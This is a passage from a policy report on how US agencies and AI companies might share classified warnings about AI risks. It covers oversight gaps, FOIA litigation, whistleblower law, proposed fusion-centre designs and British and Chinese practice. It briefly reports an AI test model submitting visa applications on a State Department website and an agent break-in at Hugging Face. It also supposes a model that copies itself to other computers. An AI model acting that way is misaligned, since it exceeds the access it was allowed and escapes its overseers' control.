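No reform would remove the danger to the informant in the group of five, stop a useful channel from attracting spies, or let outsiders correct evidence they can't see. Sharing a test avoids some of these problems, but it suits nuclear weapons unusually well because the basic science is 80 years old and a good list of warning signs should stay useful for years. In biology, AI tools had already found ways past DNA screening by 2025, so an agency would have to keep rewriting the list. Each new version could show an attacker which methods the government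 had just begun to worry about.

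## Who can check a channel that works in secret?

When the NSA tests an unreleased AI model, the agency wants to keep its methods secret and the developer wants to do the same for its product. This secrecy is reasonable, but because of it outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on a warning, whether officials favoured one company over its rivals, or whether users' conversations reached a spy agency.

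*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example of favouritism that could go unseen. Before an election, officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful model, and turn down the Democrats. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened, but the rules for choosing trusted partners are secret, so nobody outside could rule it out.

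Companies may also have shaped the rules. In their comments on the draft framework for testing models before release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to be allowed to compare versions of a model during development without interference. The White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The request may have been sensible, but developers outside the briefings had no obvious way to comment on it.

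### Five senators and nine questions

Congress has the strongest formal powers to inspect a secret channel. By law, the intelligence agencies must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, and committee members can read classified reports. But the Commerce Department's tests of AI models aren't intelligence activities, and other committees oversee that department.

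Five Democratic senators put nine questions to six senior officials in a U.S. Senate letter of 3 August 2026, the day the White House announced that its framework was finished. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that the government might have had real security concerns when it acted against Anthropic's models in June. They objected to standards that nobody could see or predict. They wanted to know:

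- when officials would restrict a model, under what law, and which agencies would decide;
- whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company could offer technical evidence or appeal;
- how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous capability;
- what records officials kept when they asked a company to change a model, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls.

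The remaining questions were about customers losing access to American models and turning to Chinese ones. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

No public answer has emerged. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that on 6 October, about a month after the deadline, two Democratic senators were asking the administration about industry influence on the unreleased framework. The administration could have replied in secret, but the senators wanted an unclassified answer.

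Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). His signature shows the limits of oversight by people with access to secrets. Either the agencies hadn't told him how the process worked, or they had told him in a form he couldn't repeat to voters, companies or most of his colleagues. In September the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded that all 100 senators receive a classified briefing on frontier AI testing, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

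The five senators were in the minority, so they could request information but not compel anyone to provide it. That changes in January, because Democrats won both chambers and are promising subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration can still respond to a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, and the dispute can last longer than the model in question stays on the market.

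Congress can also seek information from the companies directly. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. OpenAI pointed to the detailed report it had already published. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had suddenly stopped publishing its findings, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had since asked the centre, now renamed CAISSI, to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a White House patron could get the centre more than its current $10 million a year.

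### Inspectors general and open meetings

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can read most of what outsiders can't. They could compare how the NSA treated two companies with similar models, which neither company could do. They have checked the cyber threat system for misuse of personal information because the 2015 sharing law requires them to report every two years. Congress has passed no such law for the testing framework, so an inspector general would have to choose to examine it.

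The Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can stop an NSA inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must then give Congress the reasons. Inspectors general also have less job security than they seemed to. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

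The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 offers a more public check. When an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to give it collective advice, the group must normally announce its meetings, hold them in public and keep minutes. NISPPAC, the committee on industrial security, works this way, so outsiders know that a company representative complained in March about slow access to compartmented intelligence.

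The exemptions cover most of the relevant channels. The act doesn't apply to committees that advise the CIA, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt ODNI's. Other agencies can close a meeting to the public when it will discuss secrets, as officials did in March 2012 when the biosecurity board heard its classified briefing on bird flu. Homeland Security can exempt its own committees, as it did with CIPAC. A task force made up entirely of federal officials falls outside the act, and so does a meeting between officials and a single company, such as the talks that brought Fable 5 back. Some of this secrecy is justified, since no company would describe an unpatched flaw at a public meeting.

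### Thirty records, all withheld

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, used it on 7 August to ask four agencies for the testing framework, but not the classified benchmark, and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and that courts can't review actions they can't identify. It also contrasts the government's silence with OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. Within about six weeks, the company had published a 37-page report and outside evaluators had published their own analysis of some 1,300 agent transcripts.

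The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

The government did have to list the records it was withholding, and the list shows that the framework is seven pages long. The only record offered on the programme's legal basis is a draft of the executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. The other 28 records are messages in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The last is dated 17 September, which is good evidence that the programme is operating, since officials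 were still approving partners then.

Some of the legal grounds look strained. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, although an official had described it as unclassified in August. The framework may contain secret passages, or officials may have classified it later. The government also cited the 2015 sharing law, apparently using a protection meant for companies' warnings to cover rules it wrote itself. It withheld the partners' names because they came from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence.

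A judge can read the records in private and order the release of some, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November. Few critics want the government to publish the hacking tests themselves. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret, but asked for its standards, requirements and structure to be made public. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen.

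A company that thinks officials have punished it can also go to court. Anthropic had some early success challenging its "supply chain risk" label, but the June order against its models would have been harder to challenge, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee court review of any order that restricts a model.

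### Reporting a danger that is legal

An employee can reveal things that no outside body thought to ask about. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, so they may not cover warnings about building such systems, which is legal. Current and former AI company employees criticized this gap in an open letter quoted by CSET.

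California's SB 53 partly closes the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would too.

| | California SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law; a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology |
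| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | Federal regulators or law enforcement, Congress, or certain people inside the company |

Neither list includes journalists or the public, so an employee who did what Coxon did without resigning first would have little protection from these provisions. A general charge of recklessness might also not count as a "specific" danger. And SB 53 doesn't cover an engineer who finds a problem but has no safety duties. The law is better on follow-up, because it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report internally and to send anyone who reports a monthly update on what they have done about it.

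Federal protection for whistleblowers still seems some way off. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and its allies listed it among the measures that deserved Congress's attention, but left it out of their minimum demands.

CSET proposes a secure line that employees could use to tell a government body when a company breaks its safety commitments or threatens national security. Callers would get legal protection and perhaps a reward. CSET suggests that CAISI or the Commerce Department's export-control office take the calls. An employee might now hesitate to call either one, because the White House wants CAISI to report to it and the export-control office issued the June order against Anthropic.

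### Reporting a danger that is classified

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance at an AI company learns from the NSA that a weakness in hospital encryption is worse than the public knows, and thinks the agency is wrong to delay a warning. SB 53 would not make it legal for the engineer to give classified information to California's Attorney General, who may have no authority to receive it.

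The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a lawful route to Congress. They take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. But the concern must involve a serious problem in an intelligence activity, and differences of opinion over policy don't count. The engineer's complaint could easily be judged a difference of opinion over policy, and a company that only volunteered its model for testing may not be a contractor.

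The route also depends on the officials who handle the complaint. In 2019 the inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and the administration released it only after a public dispute.

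### Personal data and the spy agencies

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects to NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with detailed rules. Those rules banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights and privacy but gives little detail on how. It also refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

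EPIC is mainly concerned with how agencies use AI, but its objection matters more if those agencies also receive data from AI companies, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics.

Supporters of the memorandum can reply that it repealed no law and that the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the agencies' own rules on Americans' data still apply. They can also argue that more paperwork would slow agencies down while China moved ahead. Speed matters most in an emergency, and a 1986 law already lets communications companies voluntarily give customers' messages to the government when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, though how far that law covers chatbots is unsettled.

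That reply works for a user who seems about to release a pathogen, but less well for routine sharing, where nobody would know if an agency had broken the rules. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and activists. They couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages, partly because the programme was secret.

Hersman would have AI companies withhold logs that identify users, but an agency can't match suspicious prompts to suspicious purchases without knowing whose account the prompts came from. A company could first describe the pattern of prompts, and name the user only in an emergency or when officials obtained a legal order. An inspector general could then count how often officials asked for names and how often the suspicion proved justified.

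### A second opinion on the NSA's verdicts

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint research centres with cleared staff, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what the organisations do.

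An extra assessor could use up scarce time, since the government has a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it, and each extra reader of a secret benchmark could leak it. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would add delay and expense, but considers both manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. The centres could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark once and then reviewing a sample of past verdicts, which wouldn't hold up any new model. Publishing criteria for trusted partners wouldn't use any of the 30 days or reveal who the partners were.

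Independence is the harder problem, because these centres depend for money on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, though not on AI companies. A single Pentagon contracting decision can threaten an adviser's work, as JASON found in 2019. An assessor would need a long contract that the NSA couldn't end, and the right to take disagreements to the intelligence committees.

Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could find out whether a company passed on a warning, but they would need the agencies' cooperation to learn what officials did with it.

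## How could a permanent channel be built?

The AI task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has a 120-day charter. The White House may then extend it or give the task force's functions to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Researchers have proposed several designs for a permanent channel that such an agency could run. The designs differ on who should receive a company's warning, how much secret intelligence the company should get in return, and whether warnings should be voluntary.

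### The main designs

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Threat Fusion Center, which Hersman put forward in July 2026. A fusion centre is an office where staff from several bodies combine their information and analyse it together. Hersman modelled the proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Congress wrote into law in 2004 to bring together what US agencies knew about terrorism. Agency and company staff would exchange findings every day, test models against classified data and judge whether publishing research would help attackers. Companies would help govern the centre to make sure that they got information back. The centre would not do any spying or policing. To reduce antitrust problems, it would pool anonymised data so that rival companies did not have to send it to one another.

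Hersman would begin with biological risks and rehearse crises with both sides early on. The proposal does not name a host agency.

In a memo published that May, Rosen and Covino propose splitting the work between two existing offices. CAISI would take reports from companies and outside testers. ODNI would combine them with classified intelligence and send warnings to CISA, other agencies and industry. ODNI would also list signs that AI is nearing a dangerous threshold, each tied to a response such as tighter export controls. In an emergency, a council named REACT would call up outside experts who already have clearances from a National AI Reserve Corps. Rosen and Covino also ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times its current budget.

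The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published that memo, had published a different plan two years earlier, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024). The plan borrows a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Its "finders" are company testers, government evaluators or independent researchers who discover that a model can do something dangerous. They report to a small office, the "coordinator", which sends each finding to "defenders", a working group of agencies and others who can act on that kind of danger.

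The office would need an estimated 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the top of that range, each employee would handle one report every three or four working days, which is enough time to sort reports but not to test models. Companies would leave their models' architecture, training data and training methods out of the reports, because the office wouldn't need this information and spies would want it.

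CSET prefers to extend existing bodies, so that work can start before Congress passes new legislation. CISA's joint planning group could share more intelligence about attacks on AI companies, and the Frontier Model Forum could act as the security agencies' point of contact with its members. The national laboratories would continue their classified tests. Homeland Security would plan for AI emergencies, because it already coordinates the agencies responsible for power, water and other infrastructure. CAISI or the Commerce Department's export-control office could receive the most sensitive reports and pass them on. This would be quick and cheap, but CSET does not make any one office responsible for coordinating this work.

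RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about stopping spies from stealing or sabotaging models. It compares four ways to improve AI companies' security. Three set standards and check that companies meet them. The fourth leaves companies to regulate themselves while the government helps, partly by sharing intelligence through a single liaison agency.

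In an example from Mitch and colleagues, an intelligence agency learns that someone is sending deceptive emails to AI companies and writes a tear line about it. The liaison agency passes this to the companies' security teams, who search their systems. They report back even if they find nothing, because otherwise nobody could distinguish a company that found nothing from one that never looked. The liaison agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence agencies. It then sends more detail to any company that found signs of the attack. Mitch and colleagues rate this fourth option low for security and likely compliance, but high for limiting the burden on companies.

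In the table, the "disclosure office" is the coordinator from the 2024 plan and the "liaison agency" is RAND's fourth option.

| | AI Threat Fusion Center | ODNI hub | Disclosure office | Existing bodies | Liaison agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Undecided | ODNI, with CAISI receiving industry reports | Undecided; candidates are CAISI, the export-control office, CISA and the Energy Department | Several, including CISA, CAISI and Homeland Security | One agency, perhaps CISA, the NSA or CAISI |
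| Legal authority | NSPM-11 to start; perhaps new law on export controls | White House decision; a statute for CAISI | Preferably an act of Congress | Mostly existing powers; new law on transparency | Mostly existing powers; a clearer 2015 sharing law |
| Who is cleared | A small core from government and companies; one-time briefings for others | Reserve experts | Not specified | Not specified | Some company staff; tear lines for the rest |
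| From companies | Suspicious use, risky prompts, findings about models | Risk reports; access to internal models | Results of dangerous-capability tests; planned safeguards | Capabilities, incidents, threat intelligence | Signs of attack; negative results |
| To companies | Classified intelligence and joint assessments | Threat intelligence at suitable secrecy levels | Findings they can help to counter | Threat intelligence, security advice, classified testing | Tear lines, threat assessments, trial attacks, staff vetting |
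| Protection for companies | Firewall against punishment; safe harbours | Not specified | Shields against regulators, leaks of trade secrets and public-records requests | Not specified | The 2015 law's protections, extended to AI |
| Independent scientists | Possible temporary staff | Reserve corps; emergency council; accredited testers | May report findings; may join working groups | More access to models, with legal protection | Consulted on security standards |
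| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear first | Misuse, loss of control, theft of models | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Misuse, loss of control, theft of models | Theft and sabotage of models |
| Annual cost | Not given; shared with companies | At least $84 million for CAISI alone | About $8 million | Not given | Not given |

Scientists outside government have the clearest role in the ODNI hub and the disclosure office. The reserve corps would spare them an eight-month wait for a clearance during a crisis, and the disclosure office would let a university researcher report a finding without an invitation. According to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists' plan for independent checks on the NSA's tests would also bring in research centres such as MITRE's. MITRE already administers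 JASON. Clayton's task force has promised scientists less. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), President Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

### One warning, three routes

Suppose a company's tests suggest that an unreleased model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. O'Brien and colleagues work through a similar case. The other two routes below follow from the roles that Hersman and Rosen and Covino give each office, with a few gaps filled by inference.

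**The disclosure office.** The company first sends a standard form to the coordinator. The report is unclassified, but the office restricts who can read it. The coordinator passes it to a working group on AI and biology, led by the Pentagon or the health department. The lead agency checks the finding in a government laboratory and brings in disease specialists and weapons nonproliferation officials. If the danger is urgent and could kill hundreds of people or more, the President and the National Security Council take over coordination. Agencies can ask the company to limit who uses the model, and can start working with DNA synthesis companies on better screening and with vaccine developers on countermeasures. If the company hides the result, its outside testers can report it through a whistleblower line.

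**The ODNI hub.** The company tells CAISI, and CAISI staff run their own tests, in a classified setting if necessary. CAISI then tells ODNI, where analysts compare the result with secret intelligence on groups that want such weapons. Their assessment would probably be Top Secret. If the case crosses a severity threshold that officials set beforehand, REACT calls up cleared biologists from the reserve to judge the threat and the response plans. ODNI sends the full assessment to officials with the right clearances and a less secret version to the company.

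One of the company's cleared employees takes the result straight to the AI Threat Fusion Center. Analysts and company experts study it alongside the secret intelligence and test the model on the centre's classified computers. The centre alerts the agencies that would handle a crisis and advises on how much of the finding is safe to publish. The company's other engineers receive a tear line, a version with the classified details removed. Regulators can't use the report to punish the company.

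Hersman's route combines the finding with the intelligence soonest. The disclosure office's route quickly reaches people who can prepare vaccines and screening, but the proposal lists no intelligence agency among the likely members of the biology group. Some of the listed departments have intelligence branches, but those branches might not hear of the report. Rosen and Covino's route is better at reaching intelligence agencies, but a report could get stuck in the handover from CAISI to ODNI.

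All three designs leave open who would decide whether the company may release the model. The disclosure office's working group can make requests, REACT can assess plans, and Hersman's centre can issue warnings. The company would therefore decide, unless officials found a legal power to overrule it, as they did with export controls in June 2026. A permanent channel could avoid another improvised order if the law named one official who could impose a short pause and required that official to hear from both CAISI and the company before extending it.

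### What fusion centres have achieved

The NCTC sits inside ODNI. Agencies lend it staff and give it access to their databases, so its analysts can read reports that used to stay within one agency. But in 2009 it failed to connect two warnings. That November, a Nigerian banker told the US embassy in Abuja that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing an attack and had spoken of a Nigerian. On 25 December the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His bomb burned without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

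The NCTC's analysts had access to both pieces of information. In 2010 the Senate Intelligence Committee counted 14 points of failure across the government and concluded that the centre was not organised well enough to do its job. Its staff did not believe they alone were responsible for piecing together every terrorist threat. The centre then created teams to pursue fragmentary leads. An AI fusion centre could similarly fail to connect a suspicious purchase with a suspicious set of prompts if nobody had the job of comparing them.

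One failure doesn't show that the NCTC was a bad idea. Its successes are harder to count, because agencies seldom explain how they stopped a plot.

State and local fusion centres have a worse record. From 2003, federal grants helped pay for dozens of offices where police could receive national intelligence and report possible signs of terrorism. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining them and published its findings in October 2012. Homeland Security staff at the centres had drafted 610 reports in 13 months. Reviewers cancelled 188 because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' rights. Many of the others came out months late. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat. Homeland Security could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centres.

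The department defended the centres, and officials credited them with helping to uncover plots, including one in 2009 to bomb the New York subway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). The FBI learned of that plot from an intercepted email, and the Colorado centre helped with the investigation once it had begun. A better defence is that the subcommittee concentrated on reports sent to Washington. The centres also pass federal warnings to local police and help with their cases, work that is harder to measure. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the parent committee, rejected the subcommittee's central criticism.

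The subcommittee also found that Homeland Security did not judge reporting officers on the quality of their reports. An AI channel could easily repeat that mistake by counting the warnings it received. It would be more useful to measure how often a warning led someone to change a safeguard, open an investigation or rule out a suspicion. O'Brien and colleagues want companies and agencies to agree beforehand on what deserves a report, since one person might use "high" risk to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

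New offices can also go unused. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which ISACs or similar bodies were the main source for only 17% of the security staff who used threat intelligence. Someone from industry told them that the government sends too much technical detail, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few of the broad assessments that executives need. They therefore advise officials to ask AI companies what information they want before building anything, including the proposed AI-ISAC.

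### Intelligence agency or civilian office?

An intelligence host can read the secret evidence and ask other agencies for more, whereas a civilian host such as CAISI depends on their cooperation. The 2024 plan considered only civilian offices as hosts, but by 2026 the institute behind it had published a memo favouring ODNI, and the White House had put its task force under the intelligence director. The change is understandable, because a test result is more useful to someone who also knows which groups are looking for a weapon.

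Companies and their users have reason to be wary of an intelligence agency as host, since it might exploit a dangerous model or misuse personal data. Hersman cites the NCTC's legal rules on information about Americans as the kind of protection an AI centre would need. But officials can loosen such rules. In 2012 the Attorney General approved new guidelines that let the NCTC keep some databases for up to five years, instead of the previous 180 days, even if they included Americans with no known link to terrorism.

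An intelligence agency isn't necessarily a more permanent host than a civilian body either. In August 2025 ODNI announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40% and move the work of its centre on weapons proliferation and biosecurity into other units. That centre would have been an obvious place for the biological work Hersman wants to start with.

Egan and colleagues argue for civilian leadership, with CAISI in charge of AI risk across the government. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly lead a working group on AI and national security, which would report regularly to Congress. CAISI already knows the companies and how to test their models, but in 2026 it faced pressure from the White House over what it published. A statute would give it some protection from such pressure.

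Rosen and Covino's division of labour looks like the best compromise. Companies would deal mainly with civilian testers, and CAISI could remove information that ODNI didn't need. A few intelligence analysts working inside CAISI would shorten the handover. They could tell its staff which results were urgent, and the staff could explain to them what a test score did and did not show.

### One place to report, several to respond

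In 2026 Anthropic had to report that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the State Department's public website in August and another in May. The company told the department, which had not processed any of them, and assured the White House task force that the activity had stopped, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. In this case it was clear whose website was involved, but a company with a model that can copy itself to other computers, or a graduate student who finds a gap in DNA screening, would have a harder time knowing whom to call.

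To solve this, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single coordinating office that would receive reports but not respond to all of them. The Energy Department has expertise in nuclear weapons and the health department in disease, and neither could do the other's work. If no existing agency was responsible for a danger, such as a model that copied itself, the coordinating office would handle it until a more suitable agency was found. That rule might have helped in 2009, when the NCTC's staff did not see the whole problem as their responsibility.

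A single office could also become a bottleneck and a target for spies. The 2024 plan reduces both risks, because companies could still call an official they knew at another agency, and the coordinator would collect only what it needed to sort reports. The detailed evidence could stay with the company and the responding agency. The plan would still depend on the coordinator following up, since sending a report to several agencies doesn't ensure that any of them will act.

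### Should companies have a choice?

The United States briefly required companies to report some AI test results to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies send the Commerce Department results for certain powerful models. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues warned that this law might not support a complex, indefinite reporting system and asked Congress to write a stronger one, but Congress did not. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the requirement.

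The administration has since partly reversed course. At its first meeting, on 15 October, Clayton's task force set up a committee on reporting and response under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The committee's work includes ways for AI companies to send the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The group's charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such notices, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That month the task force called reporting and fixing security incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but it specified no penalty or way to check compliance. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the effort lacked a lasting strategy backed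 by Congress's authority.

A duty to report incidents would not clearly cover the biological finding in the worked example, because nobody has broken into anything or got past a safeguard, and the company's test has worked as intended. The finding could reach the government only as one of the "other issues". If the task force wants warnings before harm occurs, its rules should name dangerous test results.

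Voluntary schemes are easier to start and may bring in more tentative information. Hersman would offer companies protection from lawsuits and export-control charges to encourage them to join. If Congress passes no law, O'Brien and colleagues would use written agreements in which a company promises accurate and complete reports, and the agency promises to protect them and, as far as the law allows, use them only for agreed purposes. But a company that expects its result to delay a profitable release can decline to sign, which is a good reason to prepare the compulsory fallback that Egan and colleagues want.

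A mixed system would suit the different kinds of information better. The law could require companies to report any test result above an agreed danger threshold, and leave suspicions, near misses and half-understood results to a voluntary channel where reports could not lead to punishment. The 2024 plan already combines penalties for failing to report with protection for what a company reports. Officials would also need a way to check companies' reports. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, said in October that it was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, and suggested that outside auditors might help, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

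### AI alone or all catastrophic risks?

Nearly all of these plans cover only AI, though some are broader than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* covers loss of human control and strategic surprise as well as weapons, while RAND's fourth option deals mainly with theft and sabotage. None of these plans would clearly help a DNA synthesis company that received a suspicious order from a customer who hadn't used AI.

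A channel for every catastrophic risk would fill that gap and fit the 2022 law on global catastrophic risk. It would also need experts on everything from pandemics to supervolcanoes, most of whose work would overlap little. Many state fusion centres widened their work from terrorism to all crimes and hazards, partly because local police had more use for help with drugs and burglary. That made sense for the police but left less attention for terrorism, the rare danger that had justified the centres' federal grants.

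Volcanologists and astronomers have little need for a secret channel. They can usually publish their warnings, because a warning doesn't change how a volcano or an asteroid behaves. The case for a protected channel is strongest where publication could help an attacker or expose a source, mainly with deliberate threats and some dangerous technologies.

Biology would therefore be a sensible place to widen an AI channel. An engineered pathogen is equally dangerous whether its maker used a frontier model, a specialised design tool or a textbook, and the same disease specialists and intelligence analysts would have to assess it. If Hersman's centre starts with biological risks, it could accept warnings from DNA synthesis companies and university laboratories at once. Those companies and laboratories would need new legal protections, since the 2015 law would help them little.

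## How do other governments do it, and can channels cross borders?

Some American researchers want CAISI to become a well-funded civilian office that leads the government's work on AI risk. Britain already has an office like that, while China gets much of its information by ordering companies to report it. Neither government can rely only on its own arrangements, because a runaway AI agent or an infectious disease can reach another country before officials agree on what they may tell foreigners.

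### Britain's civilian testers

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science department. It grew out of a 2023 taskforce whose advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. In February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", which UKTN (2025) interpreted as a sign of its focus on national security.

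Companies voluntarily let the British institute test their models, as they do with CAISI. By late 2024, Britain also had a process for involving its security services in the most sensitive tests. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) thought Britain might be further along than the United States, and its lead has probably grown since. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. The US government hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

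The two governments also treat the testers' conclusions differently. In November 2026 the British institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning with high uncertainty that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, quoted the institute's conclusion to a parliamentary committee two days later, and asked the institute to publish the letter. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its findings.

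Britain's weakness is that most of the companies it needs are American. When the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the order, read literally, applied to the British testers who had helped check the models' safeguards before launch. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among people outside the United States who work on AI policy.

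### Company staff inside GCHQ

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps companies and public bodies defend themselves against hackers, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its nearest American counterpart, CISA, is part of a civilian department. In 2017 the centre started Industry 100, a scheme named after its original plan to bring in up to 100 people from companies. Participants need a security clearance and work at the centre part-time, often for a day a week or less, while their employers continue to pay them.

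A bank's analyst might spend Mondays helping the centre study a criminal group and the rest of the week defending the bank. The analyst can't repeat secrets to colleagues, but can tell the centre when a planned warning leaves out a detail that banks need. Hersman has proposed similar staff exchanges for AI in the United States. The British scheme costs the government little, but small companies can rarely spare anyone, and the centre has to stop seconded staff from using what they learn about their competitors.

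Like the NSA, GCHQ has reasons both to fix security flaws and to exploit them. Under its published procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws, the chief executive of its National Cyber Security Centre chairs the senior oversight committee. That gives defenders more influence than they have in the American process, where the NSA runs the secretariat, but those who want to fix flaws and those who want to exploit them still work for the same agency.

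Britain is also moving towards compulsory reporting. A bill before Parliament would require essential services and data centres to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The planned American rule would allow 72 hours.

### How China gets its information

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, Chinese companies must assess the safety of many public chatbots and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The required tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and other forbidden or harmful output. A national framework updated in September 2025 also addresses loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding.

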